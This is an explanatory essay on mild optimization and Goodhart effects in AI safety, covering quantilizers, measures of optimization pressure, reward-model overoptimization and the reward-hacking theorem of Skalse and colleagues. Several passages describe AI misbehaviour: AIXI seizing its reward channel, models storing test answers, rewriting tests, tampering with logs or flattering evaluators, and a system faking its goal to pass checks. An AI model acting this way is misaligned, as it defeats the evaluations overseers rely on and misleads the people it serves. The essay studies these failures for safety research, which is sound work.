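# Mild optimization: why strong optimization exposes flaws in AI systems, and whether AI can be built to optimize less

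## What does it mean for an AI to optimize mildly?

Mild optimization is a proposal from AI safety research for an AI that pursues its goal until it has done an adequate job, without continuing to search for the most extreme way to score higher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the idea in *Mild optimization*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. In his example, someone asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. It isn't designed to keep improving the twentieth decimal place of its score, so it doesn't go on to fill galaxies with pink cars.

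The worry is that filling galaxies with cars follows from a standard way of describing a rational agent, rather than from a bug that any engineer would catch. In this description, every possible outcome has a number, its utility, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Because an action's outcome is rarely certain, each action has an expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a pink car is worth 1 and no pink car is worth 0, a plan with a 99.9% chance of success has an expected utility of 0.999. A maximizer is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility. It will choose a plan with a 99.99% chance of success over the 99.9% plan, however much damage the 99.99% plan does, unless the damage also affects the utility.

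Usually some of the damage does not appear there. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a maximizer whose task is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. The true objective is what the trader's designers actually want, even if nobody can write it down: money, but without a crash, and probably with a hundred other conditions. The money is a proxy, meaning the score that the system has or learns in place of the true objective. With language models the proxy is often a reward model, a second network that learns from comparisons to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) starts from the premise that such a model is an imperfect proxy.

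To compare how strongly two systems optimize, you also need a starting point, called the base distribution. This is the spread of actions or outputs before any selection for a high score, such as what a human would do in the same job or what a language model writes before anyone tunes it. If the task is painting a car, the base distribution often includes using a spray gun but almost never includes building self-replicating nanomachines.

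The simplest way to move away from a base distribution is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy model that gives a good answer or a bad one with equal probability. Best-of-n returns the bad answer a quarter of the time with two draws, and about one time in a thousand with ten.

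### Origin of the term

Before 2015, people had already suggested that machines should settle for good enough. Nick Bostrom did so in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, borrowing the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means accepting any option that passes a threshold. The more specific proposal came out of MIRI in 2015 and 2016. Jessica Taylor's 2015 paper introduced the quantilizer, an agent that picks an action at random from the top few percent of a base distribution instead of taking the best one. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, March 2016) listed mild optimization, also called "soft optimization", as an open problem.

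He set two requirements for a solution. It has to capture what people mean by not trying so hard that you hunt down every loophole. It also has to be reflectively stable, meaning that an agent able to change itself or build other agents would keep its way of deciding. An AI that paints one car without optimizing hard, but first builds a second AI that optimizes without restraint, fails the second requirement.

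The same year, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) made mild optimization the seventh of eight research topics in a MIRI agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They wanted systems that use enough resources to achieve their goals "pretty well, with pretty high probability", and they called the field wide open. Another name, "limited optimization", appears in the subtitle of Taylor's quantilizer paper and as the heading of a passage on the same family of methods in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

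### How to measure optimization pressure

"Not trying so hard" is too vague for most of the technical work, which needs a quantity. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects options for a high score. Researchers usually measure it by how far the result departs from the base distribution. There are at least three ways to measure that departure, and they can give very different values.

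The oldest of these measures, from *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the share that are at least as good as the outcome that occurred, and takes the base-2 logarithm of one over that share to give a result in bits. The second-best outcome of eight is in the top quarter, which is 2 bits. An outcome in the top 1 in 1,000 is about 10 bits, since halving a set ten times leaves 1/1,024 of it, and one in the top trillionth is about 40. If some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, you weight them by the base distribution, and the share becomes the chance of doing at least this well without optimization.

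Another way to measure optimization is to compare each action's probability with its probability in the base distribution. The measure is the largest factor by which any action has become likelier, and a limit on that factor is called a probability cap. For example, if a system picks at random from the top 1 in 1,000 options, each option it keeps becomes 1,000 times likelier, so the largest factor is 1,000. This measure is useful for limiting the risk of rare disasters. If the base distribution describes a human worker who would take some ruinous action once in a million jobs, a system with a cap of 1,000 would take it at most once in a thousand jobs, even if nobody knew in advance which action was ruinous.

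Then there is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which is the measure that machine learning papers mostly use. Write B(a) for the probability of an action in the base distribution and P(a) for its probability after optimization. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, B) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log \frac{P(a)}{B(a)}$$

To calculate the KL divergence, we take the logarithm of the factor by which each action's probability has changed, then average over the actions the optimized system takes. The result is in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The system that picks at random from the top 1 in 1,000 actions makes each of those actions 1,000 times as likely, so its KL divergence is about 10 bits, or 6.9 nats.

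The measures have agreed so far only because the example is so simple. Suppose a system follows its base distribution 99% of the time and in the other 1% takes one particular action that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution. That action is now about 10,000 times likelier, but the KL divergence is only about 0.12 bits, because KL is an average and an action taken 1% of the time adds little to it. KL gives the better picture of how much has changed if the action is odd but harmless, but it is close to useless if the action is catastrophic, and then you need the cap.

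Gao and colleagues describe the same weakness more generally, noting that a small, well-aimed change can substantially alter a model's behavior while adding little KL. A model can also drift in ways unrelated to the score, which adds KL without adding any relevant optimization. In their experiments, reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, used far more KL than best-of-n. They conclude that KL works well for tracking one method as it is pushed harder, but is unsuitable for comparing the amount of optimization between methods.

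Many papers put the KL divergence of best-of-n at log n − (n−1)/n, which for n = 1,000 is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. It is roughly right when a model has a huge number of possible outputs and rarely produces the same one twice. It is badly off in their two-answer toy model, where the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit however many draws you take, because once the good answer is nearly certain, more draws change almost nothing.

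Theorists often treat optimization pressure as a number they can raise or lower, without choosing a unit for it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a starting distribution, a target to score by and a number k for optimizing power, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution stays the same. Raising k never lowers the expected score on the target, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to outcomes close to the highest score available. One such rule multiplies the starting probability of each outcome x by $e^{k\,g(x)}$, where g(x) is its score, and then rescales so that the total is 1. If two outcomes start out equally likely and score 1 and 0, the better one is 2.7 times likelier than the other at k = 1 and about 22,000 times likelier at k = 10. But the same k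 can mean different amounts of optimization under different rules, because the definition also allows an optimizer that jumps straight to a top-scoring outcome at any k above zero.

No measure of optimization is generally accepted. Yudkowsky's bits depend only on the ranking, so the second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of the problem, tries to account for the size of the differences by measuring every utility relative to the worst outcome, but finds that you can push the result as low as you like by adding a horrible enough outcome, even one that has no chance of happening. Every measure here is also affected by any arbitrary choices in the base distribution, so a plan that looks extreme next to what an office worker would do may look ordinary next to what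 an engineer would do. This probably doesn't undermine the case for mildness, which mostly needs a way to tell more pressure from less within one system.

### Limited goals, low impact and low intelligence

An AI with a modest goal may still need to optimize mildly. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that a system can fully satisfy within a bounded space, a limited time and a limited amount of effort, and tests the idea on Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. This goal covers one cauldron and has a deadline, and a few buckets of water are enough to reach the maximum utility.

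A maximizer with this utility still floods the workshop. It can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera may be faulty or its memory corrupt. One more bucket always raises the probability slightly, so it keeps adding water even though its goal is limited. A satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success does not need to flood the workshop, but it could still choose a plan that does.

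A low-impact measure is a penalty meant to keep an AI from changing the world more than its task needs. A simple version penalizes the difference between the world after the AI's plan and the world as it would have been if the AI had done nothing. A maximizer will optimize this penalty as relentlessly as the task, so adding it doesn't make the AI mild. Arbital's *Low impact* gives examples. An AI that cures cancer with the least possible impact might then cause enough deaths to keep the annual death rate unchanged. It might build a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the air. It might spread across galaxies to keep everything there on the course it would have followed anyway. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, an AI builds someone a house and lowers its impact score by keeping the owner from moving in. In each case, the impact measure is another proxy,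 and the problem comes from minimizing it as far as possible.

Weakness is the third thing people take for mildness. Taylor and colleagues remark that many AI systems of their day were mild optimizers only because they lacked the resources to optimize harder. Some engineers impose such limits deliberately. Game developers limit how many moves ahead a chess program searches so that a human opponent has a chance, and machine learning engineers stop training early so that a model does not fit its training data too closely. This works as long as the limit holds, but it doesn't show how to make a more capable system mild. The agenda's goal is a system that uses its intelligence to reach the goal quickly and with little waste, and then does not use its remaining capacity to push the score higher. Having little computing power is also not the same as applying little optimization pressure. All the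 measures above compare results with a base distribution, so a clever system that hits a one-in-a-trillion target in a millisecond has still applied about 40 bits of optimization.

Mildness is not enough on its own either, so Arbital proposes combining it with a limited goal and a low-impact penalty. For a sufficiently capable AI, some plans take little effort but have enormous effects. Releasing a machine that copies itself and paints whatever it meets might be easy, so a system that only avoids excessive effort could choose that plan. The impact penalty is meant to exclude it. The limited goal gives the system an adequate result to reach, and mildness keeps it from pursuing the last fraction of a percent of goal achievement or impact reduction.

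The argument for combining mild optimization with an impact measure is partly about security. Any impact measure people write down will probably contain a subtle flaw. A system that searches as hard as it can for the lowest impact score is quite likely to find the flaw, because such flaws produce unusually low scores. A system that accepts a fairly low score is less likely to break the measure. This argument is based on imagined cases and depends on the claim that harder search finds errors more often than gentler search does. Yudkowsky argues that designers should still remove every flaw they know about and keep mildness as a fallback for the ones they have missed.

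## Why does harder optimization expose errors in the goal?

The argument for mildness depends on the claim that harder search finds more errors. This claim is usually true. An option's proxy score is its true value plus an error, which can be positive or negative, so an option can score highly because it is good, because the proxy overrates it, or both. A system that keeps only the top scorers keeps overrated options along with good ones, and discards good options that the proxy underrates. As the selection gets stricter, the surviving option becomes more likely to be overrated, even if the system isn't looking for errors.

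How much damage this does depends on how large the errors can get and which options have them. Sometimes the best results come from optimizing as hard as possible despite the errors, and sometimes from stopping after a few tries.

### A three-output example

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) gives an example of a language model that answers a prompt with A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. The true value of an answer is the probability that it is acceptable, which is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The reward model puts 60% of its weight on that probability and 40% on an irrelevant feature, which scores 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.0 for C. The proxy scores are therefore 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C, so the worst answer gets the highest score.

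This proxy would pass most tests. It correctly ranks A above B, and those two make up 98% of the model's answers. Across the base distribution, the correlation between the proxy and the true value is about 0.88. A designer who read twenty random answers would have a two-in-three chance of never seeing C.

Gans optimizes by exponential reweighting, the $e^{k\,g(x)}$ rule from the previous section, and shows that as k grows the model ends up always answering C. Best-of-n leads to the same place with simpler arithmetic. (The best-of-n calculation is added here and isn't in Gans's paper.) It returns C if at least one of the n draws is C, which has probability $1 - 0.98^n$. It returns B only if every draw is B, which has probability $0.49^n$. Otherwise it returns A. Multiplying each probability by the true value and adding gives

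$$0.4\,(1-0.98^n) + 0.9\,(0.98^n - 0.49^n) + 0.6\,(0.49^n) \;=\; 0.4 + 0.5\,(0.98^n) - 0.3\,(0.49^n)$$

For n = 4, $0.98^4$ is 0.922 and $0.49^4$ is 0.058, so the expected true value is 0.4 + 0.461 − 0.017 = 0.844.

| Draws (n) | Chance of returning C | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
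| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

The best number of draws is four. Selection helps by removing B, and by the fourth draw little of B is left. But each further draw adds another chance of hitting C, even long after the benefit has run out. From nineteen draws onward, the user would do better with the model's first answer. The expected proxy score rises the whole way, so someone who watches only the proxy gets no warning. Overoptimization is the usual name for the range of pressure in which the proxy score still rises while the true value falls. Gao and colleagues found curves of this general shape when they measured reward models.

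The optimization method makes some difference. Exponential reweighting responds to the size of a score gap as well as to the ranking, and C scores only slightly higher than A, so the true value peaks at 0.86, when k is about 30. When k is above about 121, exponential reweighting too does worse than no optimization.

This arithmetic doesn't require C to be bad. If C's true value were 0.95, more draws would help at every n. So the argument for mildness also needs a reason to expect rare, top-scoring options to be bad.

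### Four ways to break a proxy

Goodhart's law is the common name for this kind of failure. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains how the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term Goodhart effect for cases where optimization breaks the statistical link between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four mechanisms.

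Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise. A school that admits the top 1% of applicants on a single exam gets able students but also some who guessed well that day, so the group's later work will on average be less impressive than its scores. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because any inexact measure contains some noise. Stricter selection widens the expected gap between score and ability, but if the noise is well-behaved, it still admits better students.

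Extremal Goodhart happens when selection moves into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read correctly up to its design speed and too low above it, so a rule that predicts storm damage from the gauge fails in the storms that matter most. Sometimes the relationship is the same everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version of it. A straight line can fit a gentle curve well over the observed range and badly outside it. More optimization pressure makes these errors much worse, often suddenly. They don't appear while the system stays in familiar conditions, so good results at low pressure are weak evidence of how it will perform at high pressure.

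Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the world rather than only choosing among existing options. For example, someone may build windmills where the measured wind is strongest, but each windmill slows the wind, and enough of them make the original measurements wrong. The problem grows with the size of the intervention, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that an extreme intervention can achieve less than a moderate one. The failure can also be abrupt, as when a teacher breaks the link between grades and learning by writing in higher grades.

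Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with different goals. In the standard example, which may be legend, British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The optimization pressure that matters comes from the second agent, in this case the breeders. A larger bounty makes breeding more worthwhile, and cleverer breeders find cheaper ways to exploit it, however gently the authorities optimize.

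The four kinds often occur together. Gans's example is closest to the extremal kind, since the proxy works on the 98% of answers that anyone would normally see and fails on the rest. Mild optimization should help most against this kind. It probably helps less against a single act like rewriting grades, unless such acts are also rare in the base distribution. It can't do much about an opponent who is optimizing hard.

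### Why the size of rare errors matters

Regressional Goodhart is simple enough to analyze exactly, and the analysis includes a case where the argument for mildness fails. Suppose an option's true value V and its error E are independent and normally distributed (each follows a bell curve), with mean zero. The system can measure only the score U = V + E. We want to find the expected true value of an option that scores u.

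To find out, split the value into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, V = bU + W, and choose b so that the remainder has no correlation with the score. The covariance of V with U is just var(V), because the error is independent of the value. The covariance of W with U is then var(V) − b(var(V) + var(E)), and setting this to zero fixes b. For variables that are jointly normal, zero correlation implies independence, so knowing the score reveals nothing about W, whose average stays at zero. Therefore

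$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] \;=\; u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{var}(V)}{\mathrm{var}(V)+\mathrm{var}(E)}$$

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means a higher expected value. Noise shrinks the gain but never reverses it.

For example, suppose both variances are 1, so that on average half of any score is error. An option at the top 1-in-1,000 mark scores about 4.4 and has an expected value of 2.2. At the one-in-a-million mark, the score is about 6.7 and the expected value is 3.4. A perfect proxy would have given 3.1 and 4.8, so the noise reduces the gain by about 30% at either level. The option at the 1-in-1,000 mark has about a 99.9% chance of being overrated, but it is still a better choice than anything that scores lower. The fact that hard optimization selects for errors therefore does not by itself show that anyone should optimize less.

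This conclusion depends heavily on the bell curve, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, explains. Normal distributions fall off so fast that, of the points at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least five above it. An extreme value or an extreme error is therefore so improbable that a huge total most likely comes from a fairly high value and a fairly high error. Now suppose that the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not nearly as rare as under a bell curve. Each further unit of error then reduces the probability by a smaller and smaller factor, and a huge total most likely comes from an ordinary value and an enormous error.

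For illustration, suppose the value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error exceeds any x above 1 with probability $1/x^3$. Keeping the top tenth of options by score raises their average value from 0 to about 1.3. The average falls to about 0.3 for the top thousandth and about 0.03 for the top millionth, because nearly all the extra selection goes into finding larger errors.

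The post shows that when value and error are independent, the gain in value shrinks toward zero as optimization gets stronger if two conditions hold. First, the error's tail must be heavy enough that a very large sum of such errors nearly always comes from one huge error. Second, the value's tail must be thinner than the error's by more than a linear factor. If the error's tail is instead thinner than an exponential curve, as a normal or bounded error's is, the expected value keeps growing without limit, at least when value has no ceiling. The comparison between the two tails therefore matters only when the error's tail is heavy. A designer usually doesn't know how the value of the options is distributed, so the safe course is to look for an evaluator whose errors have thin tails.

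El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach similar conclusions using a different measure, the correlation between proxy and goal among the options that survive selection. When errors are normally distributed, this correlation falls to zero extremely slowly. When errors are exponentially distributed and the goal can't exceed 1, the expected goal value rises and then levels off, so further selection neither helps nor hurts. They call this a weak Goodhart's law. When errors follow a power law, which has an even heavier tail, they find a strong Goodhart's law, in which the expected goal value rises and then drops sharply, and higher scores among the top-scoring options mean worse results.

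They also derive rough limits on how selective it is safe to be when the errors have such tails. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. These limits look too strict as a general rule, because they come from a model in which the goal has a ceiling, so there's little left to gain near the top. In the illustrative numbers above, value has no ceiling and the correlation is only about 0.76, yet keeping the top tenth is much better than keeping everything. Still, even a correlation that most people would call excellent is a poor guide to how a proxy behaves under strong selection.

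In the cases so far, strong selection has at worst done no better than no selection. It can't do worse when errors are independent, because a high score is then never evidence of low value. In Gans's example it ends at 0.4, well below the 0.743 from no selection. This is possible only because the error depends on the option: the one overrated answer is also the worst. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case. Their error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so by ordinary standards the measure is unbiased. But the error's tail is thickest for the worst options, and the expected goal falls toward minus infinity as selection tightens.

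Some dependence seems likely in practice. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of people rating plans. Complicated plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to judge, so the largest errors may occur on the plans with the most at stake. The reverse is also possible, though. Anyone can check a formal proof mechanically, so for proofs the best answers may be among the easiest to evaluate. A commenter on the post suggests averaging many independent ratings to make extreme errors rarer, but notes that human raters tend to share blind spots.

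### Proxies that are safe to push without limit

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study whether there is any imperfect proxy that a system could optimize freely. They work in reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and a reward function assigns each policy an expected total reward. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some policy above another that has a higher true reward. With an unhackable proxy, an increase in the proxy reward can never lower the true reward, however the search proceeds.

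The paper's main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though they are worth 2. Rounding can cause the same problem. A proxy that counts each room as 1 is unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the attic and bedroom together then score higher than the kitchen while being worth only 2.5.

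The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. For example, with the proxy that omits the kitchen, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns an expected true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. A robot that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, earns 0.6 on both, so it scores higher on the proxy despite its lower true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the system can choose any policy, including random ones, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it is constant and so provides no guidance. The other trivial exception is a constant true reward. For part of the proof, suppose that the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, and take one policy that is at the top of both rankings and one that is at the bottom of both.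 An agent can get any expected reward in between by tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose one of these two. Now consider some other policy, and suppose it has the same expected true reward as a coin that picks the top policy 70% of the time, but the same expected proxy reward as a 50% coin. A 60% coin is then better than this policy by the proxy and worse by the true reward, which contradicts the assumption. So every policy must be at the same point between bottom and top on both scales.

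The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only policies with almost no randomness. If the system chooses from a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, although finding it may require knowing the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues say that this standard is arguably too demanding. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny and no realistic search would find either policy. A proxy can therefore be hackable without any system ever hacking it. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would get a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but training one by accident is not a realistic concern.

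They conclude that designers have to prevent reward hacking by restricting the available policies or limiting the optimization, and they mention quantilizers among the alternatives to reward maximization. The theorem gives mild optimization only modest support. It includes no measure of optimization pressure, so it can't show that gentle optimization is safer than hard optimization. It does rule out finding a simplified reward that is safe to maximize over every possible policy.

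### Does a slightly wrong goal end in disaster?

Yudkowsky has argued for a much stronger conclusion, that human value is fragile. On this view, if powerful optimizers shaped the future according to almost the right values, it would contain almost nothing of worth. If those values left out boredom, for instance, the future might be a single ideal experience repeated endlessly. If they left out consciousness, it might be a flourishing civilization that nobody experiences.

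Whether this is true depends a lot on what "slightly wrong" means. If a proxy is within ε of the true value for every option, a maximizer loses at most 2ε. The truly best option scores at most ε below its value, the option the maximizer picks scores at least as high, and the picked option's value is at most ε below its score. In Gans's example the largest error is 0.28, so the loss can be at most 0.56, and it is actually 0.5. Maximizing a goal that is slightly wrong everywhere is therefore quite safe. Disaster requires a goal that is nearly right on the cases people have checked but badly wrong on some other option the optimizer can reach.

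The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to reconstruct the argument in his essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024), and the best case he could find for it was extremal Goodhart. The true values and the slightly wrong ones may agree over a familiar range of options, but extreme optimization searches a vastly larger range, where they stop agreeing. An option's being the best by the wrong values is then no evidence that it is good by the true ones, so we should expect it to be only as good as a random option from that larger range. This resembles the heavy-tailed result, but with a different base distribution. The random draw here is an arrangement of all the matter within reach, which is worth almost nothing, rather than an ordinary answer from a language model.

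Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, since it would need a much fuller account of when and why the agreement breaks down. He also repeats an objection from the researcher Katja Grace, who compares values with faces. Faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical human face, yet software that learns to generate faces almost never leaves out the nose. Leaving boredom or consciousness out of human values may likewise be an error that learning systems rarely make. The objection seems right about what a system produces when it imitates its training data, but the fragility argument is about searching far outside that data.

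Carlsmith tests the argument by applying it to people. The argument doesn't say how small a difference in values must be to avoid disaster, and humans differ in their values too. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering. They agree on most everyday questions, but at the extreme one wants a universe full of bliss and the other might be content with an empty one. If any small difference is fatal, then most people's ideal futures are worthless to most other people. Carlsmith doubts this and expects that many humans would do far better. He suggests that much of the fear comes from imagining a single agent with unchecked power that optimizes extremely hard, which is frightening whoever the agent is.

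Carlsmith's later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) replies to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. He grants, for the sake of argument, that values aimed at long-term outcomes lead to roughly worthless results if they aren't exactly right and something optimizes them extremely hard. But he denies that safe AI needs values of that kind. He wants AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, based on a judgment about the action in front of it rather than a calculation about the distant future. Such a system can tolerate more error because its refusals only have to work on the dangerous opportunities it actually gets, just as an image classifier can be useful without matching human judgment on every conceivable picture.

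This is a good answer to the claim that every goal must be perfect, but part of the original problem remains. As Carlsmith acknowledges, people will want some AI systems that pursue outcomes over years, and that pursuit will conflict with the rules. For example, if an AI is told to make money without breaking the law, the law will rule out some of the most profitable plans. The harder the AI searches for profit, the more likely it is to find a plan that its rule against lawbreaking allows but that the people who wrote the rule would have rejected.

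## Why does harder optimization expose errors in how the system is built?

An AI system can fail even if its goal is exactly right, because the goal is only one part of the system. The system also needs a way to judge how well each output serves the goal. Engineers may also train it in a simulator, check its work with automatic tests and restrict what it can reach. They build these parts for the situations they expect, and any of them can fail in other situations. Harder optimization takes the system into more of these unexpected situations and favors the ones where a failure raises the score.

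Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on mild optimization describes the stress that strong optimization puts on a system's flaws as one of three core reasons why an AI that is at least partly superhuman is hard to align. The entry doesn't name the other two, as a reader pointed out on LessWrong in *the two missing core reasons why aligning at least partially*. They are probably in *AI Alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a talk that compares alignment with building rockets, space probes and cryptographic systems, though neither the talk nor the entry presents these comparisons as the three reasons.

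Parts that hold up in ordinary engineering break under the stresses in a rocket. Similarly, an algorithm that works in a clumsy robot may break when it runs at a smarter-than-human level. In MIRI's transcript of *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky likens the effect to a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than fits in the memory allotted to it, overwrites something else, and then does things nobody designed it to do.

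The space probe stands for having only one attempt. Engineers can send a probe new software unless the fault is in the part that receives it, and an AI that goes wrong could also be impossible to correct. Cryptography stands for intelligent search, which may settle on an unusual path the designers never considered. Mild optimization would reduce the stress and weaken the search, but it wouldn't give anyone a second attempt.

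### Why rare flaws matter in computer security

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* contrasts bridge design with security engineering to explain why surviving past attacks is only weak evidence that a system is secure. A bridge designer needs to find one design that stays up, while a security engineer needs a design that defeats every attack, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Arbital's main example is a program that guards a dangerous action with a 20-character password. The builder puts the machine in a fortress and proves mathematically that the program can only reply "Yep" or "Nope". But the program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. If the password is all lowercase letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, far too many to guess blindly. An attacker who times the replies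 needs at most 520 different guesses, 26 for each of the 20 positions, although each must be repeated many times to average out the noise. The builder's proof is correct, but it doesn't cover timing. Researchers demonstrated a more complicated attack of this kind on real web servers in 2003.

Someone who used that machine normally would never notice the flaw. Reliability in ordinary use depends on how often people trigger a fault by accident, which can be a very poor guide to how often a search will find it. Suppose a fault affects one input in a million. A thousand ordinary uses have about a 0.1% chance of triggering it. A search that tries ten million random inputs has a 99.995% chance, and if the fault inflates the score, the search will probably keep that input.

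In security, the search for weak points comes from an attacker, but in an AI system it can come from the system's own effort to do its job. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* illustrates this with an imaginary bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them, and waits until it can bring itself down all at once. The argument requires only the search, because a search can find a weak point without any intent to do harm.

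AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a general agent, illustrates this. AIXI picks actions to maximize a number that arrives through a reward channel, and Hutter imagined that its creators would control the channel and so train it to do what they wanted. Nick Hay, a student of his, pointed out that AIXI would get a higher total by seizing the channel. The channel measures success only as long as nobody tampers with it, and AIXI considers tampering among its possible actions, so it could seize the channel without malfunctioning or being hostile.

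A commenter on Arbital's entry thinks the security comparison covers two separate worries. The first is that designers may optimize a system for X and dislike the result. The second is that they may train a system for X and get one that pursues a different goal, Y. The commenter agrees that it is reasonable to assume a maximizer will maximize well, but sees no argument that the second worry resembles security work. The entry's author replies that a system pursuing Y might deliberately behave as if it were pursuing X, so passing the known checks would be weak evidence that it pursues X. This seems right for a system capable of such deception, but the stress argument depends only on the first worry, which is much less speculative.

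### What a search would find in each part

**Learned evaluators.** Designers can know what they want and still have a faulty judge. A typical reward model gives each answer a score r, and it predicts that a person will prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to fit comparisons that people have made. For answers unlike any in those comparisons, the scores depend on whatever pattern the scoring model happened to learn. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how language models exploit these unreliable scores. Examples include longer answers, flattery, an authoritative tone and tidy formatting, which can accompany good answers but don't make an answer good. Replacing the human raters with an AI judge changes what models can exploit, because the scores then reflect what the judge fails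 to notice and the kind of language it prefers.

**Simulators.** A simulator advances in small time steps, and each step contains a small error. Suppose it moves a robot's parts forward by a thousandth of a second at a time, using only the speeds and forces at the start of each step. If a limb swings on a spring f times a second, each step of length Δt multiplies the energy of the swing by

$$1 + (2\pi f\,\Delta t)^2$$

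In reality the energy would stay the same or fall. At one swing a second, the simulated limb gains about 4% a second, which a little friction would hide. At ten swings a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold every second. A search for the robot that travels farthest would therefore tend to find one that trembles violently but would go nowhere on a real floor. Better update rules remove this error. But every simulator is an approximation, and its builders mostly check the motions they expect a robot to make.

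AI systems can fool even the automatic checks used for code and mathematics. Suppose 20 tests check a program that sorts lists. A program that sorts correctly passes all of them, but so does one that stores the 20 expected answers or rewrites the tests. Wang and colleagues describe such groups of behaviors with equal scores as equivalence classes, and argue that training moves toward whichever member is easiest to produce. If a math checker looks only at the final answer, a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same score as a proof. Their examples also include rewriting tests and tampering with logs by models that use tools, and tricks with the camera angle by robots.

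**Low-impact measures.** The earlier examples of an AI that offsets its good effects or freezes the world came from pushing an impact penalty toward zero. Yudkowsky's slides describe two other ways the penalty can fail. One measure counts how many things the AI's actions affect. This seems reasonable while the AI's model of the world is crude, but once the AI learns about gravity, it will conclude that every action affects every particle. Every plan then gets the same count, so the penalty no longer restrains the AI. This failure happens because the AI understands more, so mild optimization would not prevent it.

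The other measure makes the earlier do-nothing comparison particle by particle and adds up the differences in position:

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i^{a} - x_i^{\varnothing} \rVert$$

Weather is chaotic, so almost any action eventually sends air molecules to very different places. The AI incurs that part of the penalty whatever it does, so the penalty doesn't deter it from choosing where the air goes.

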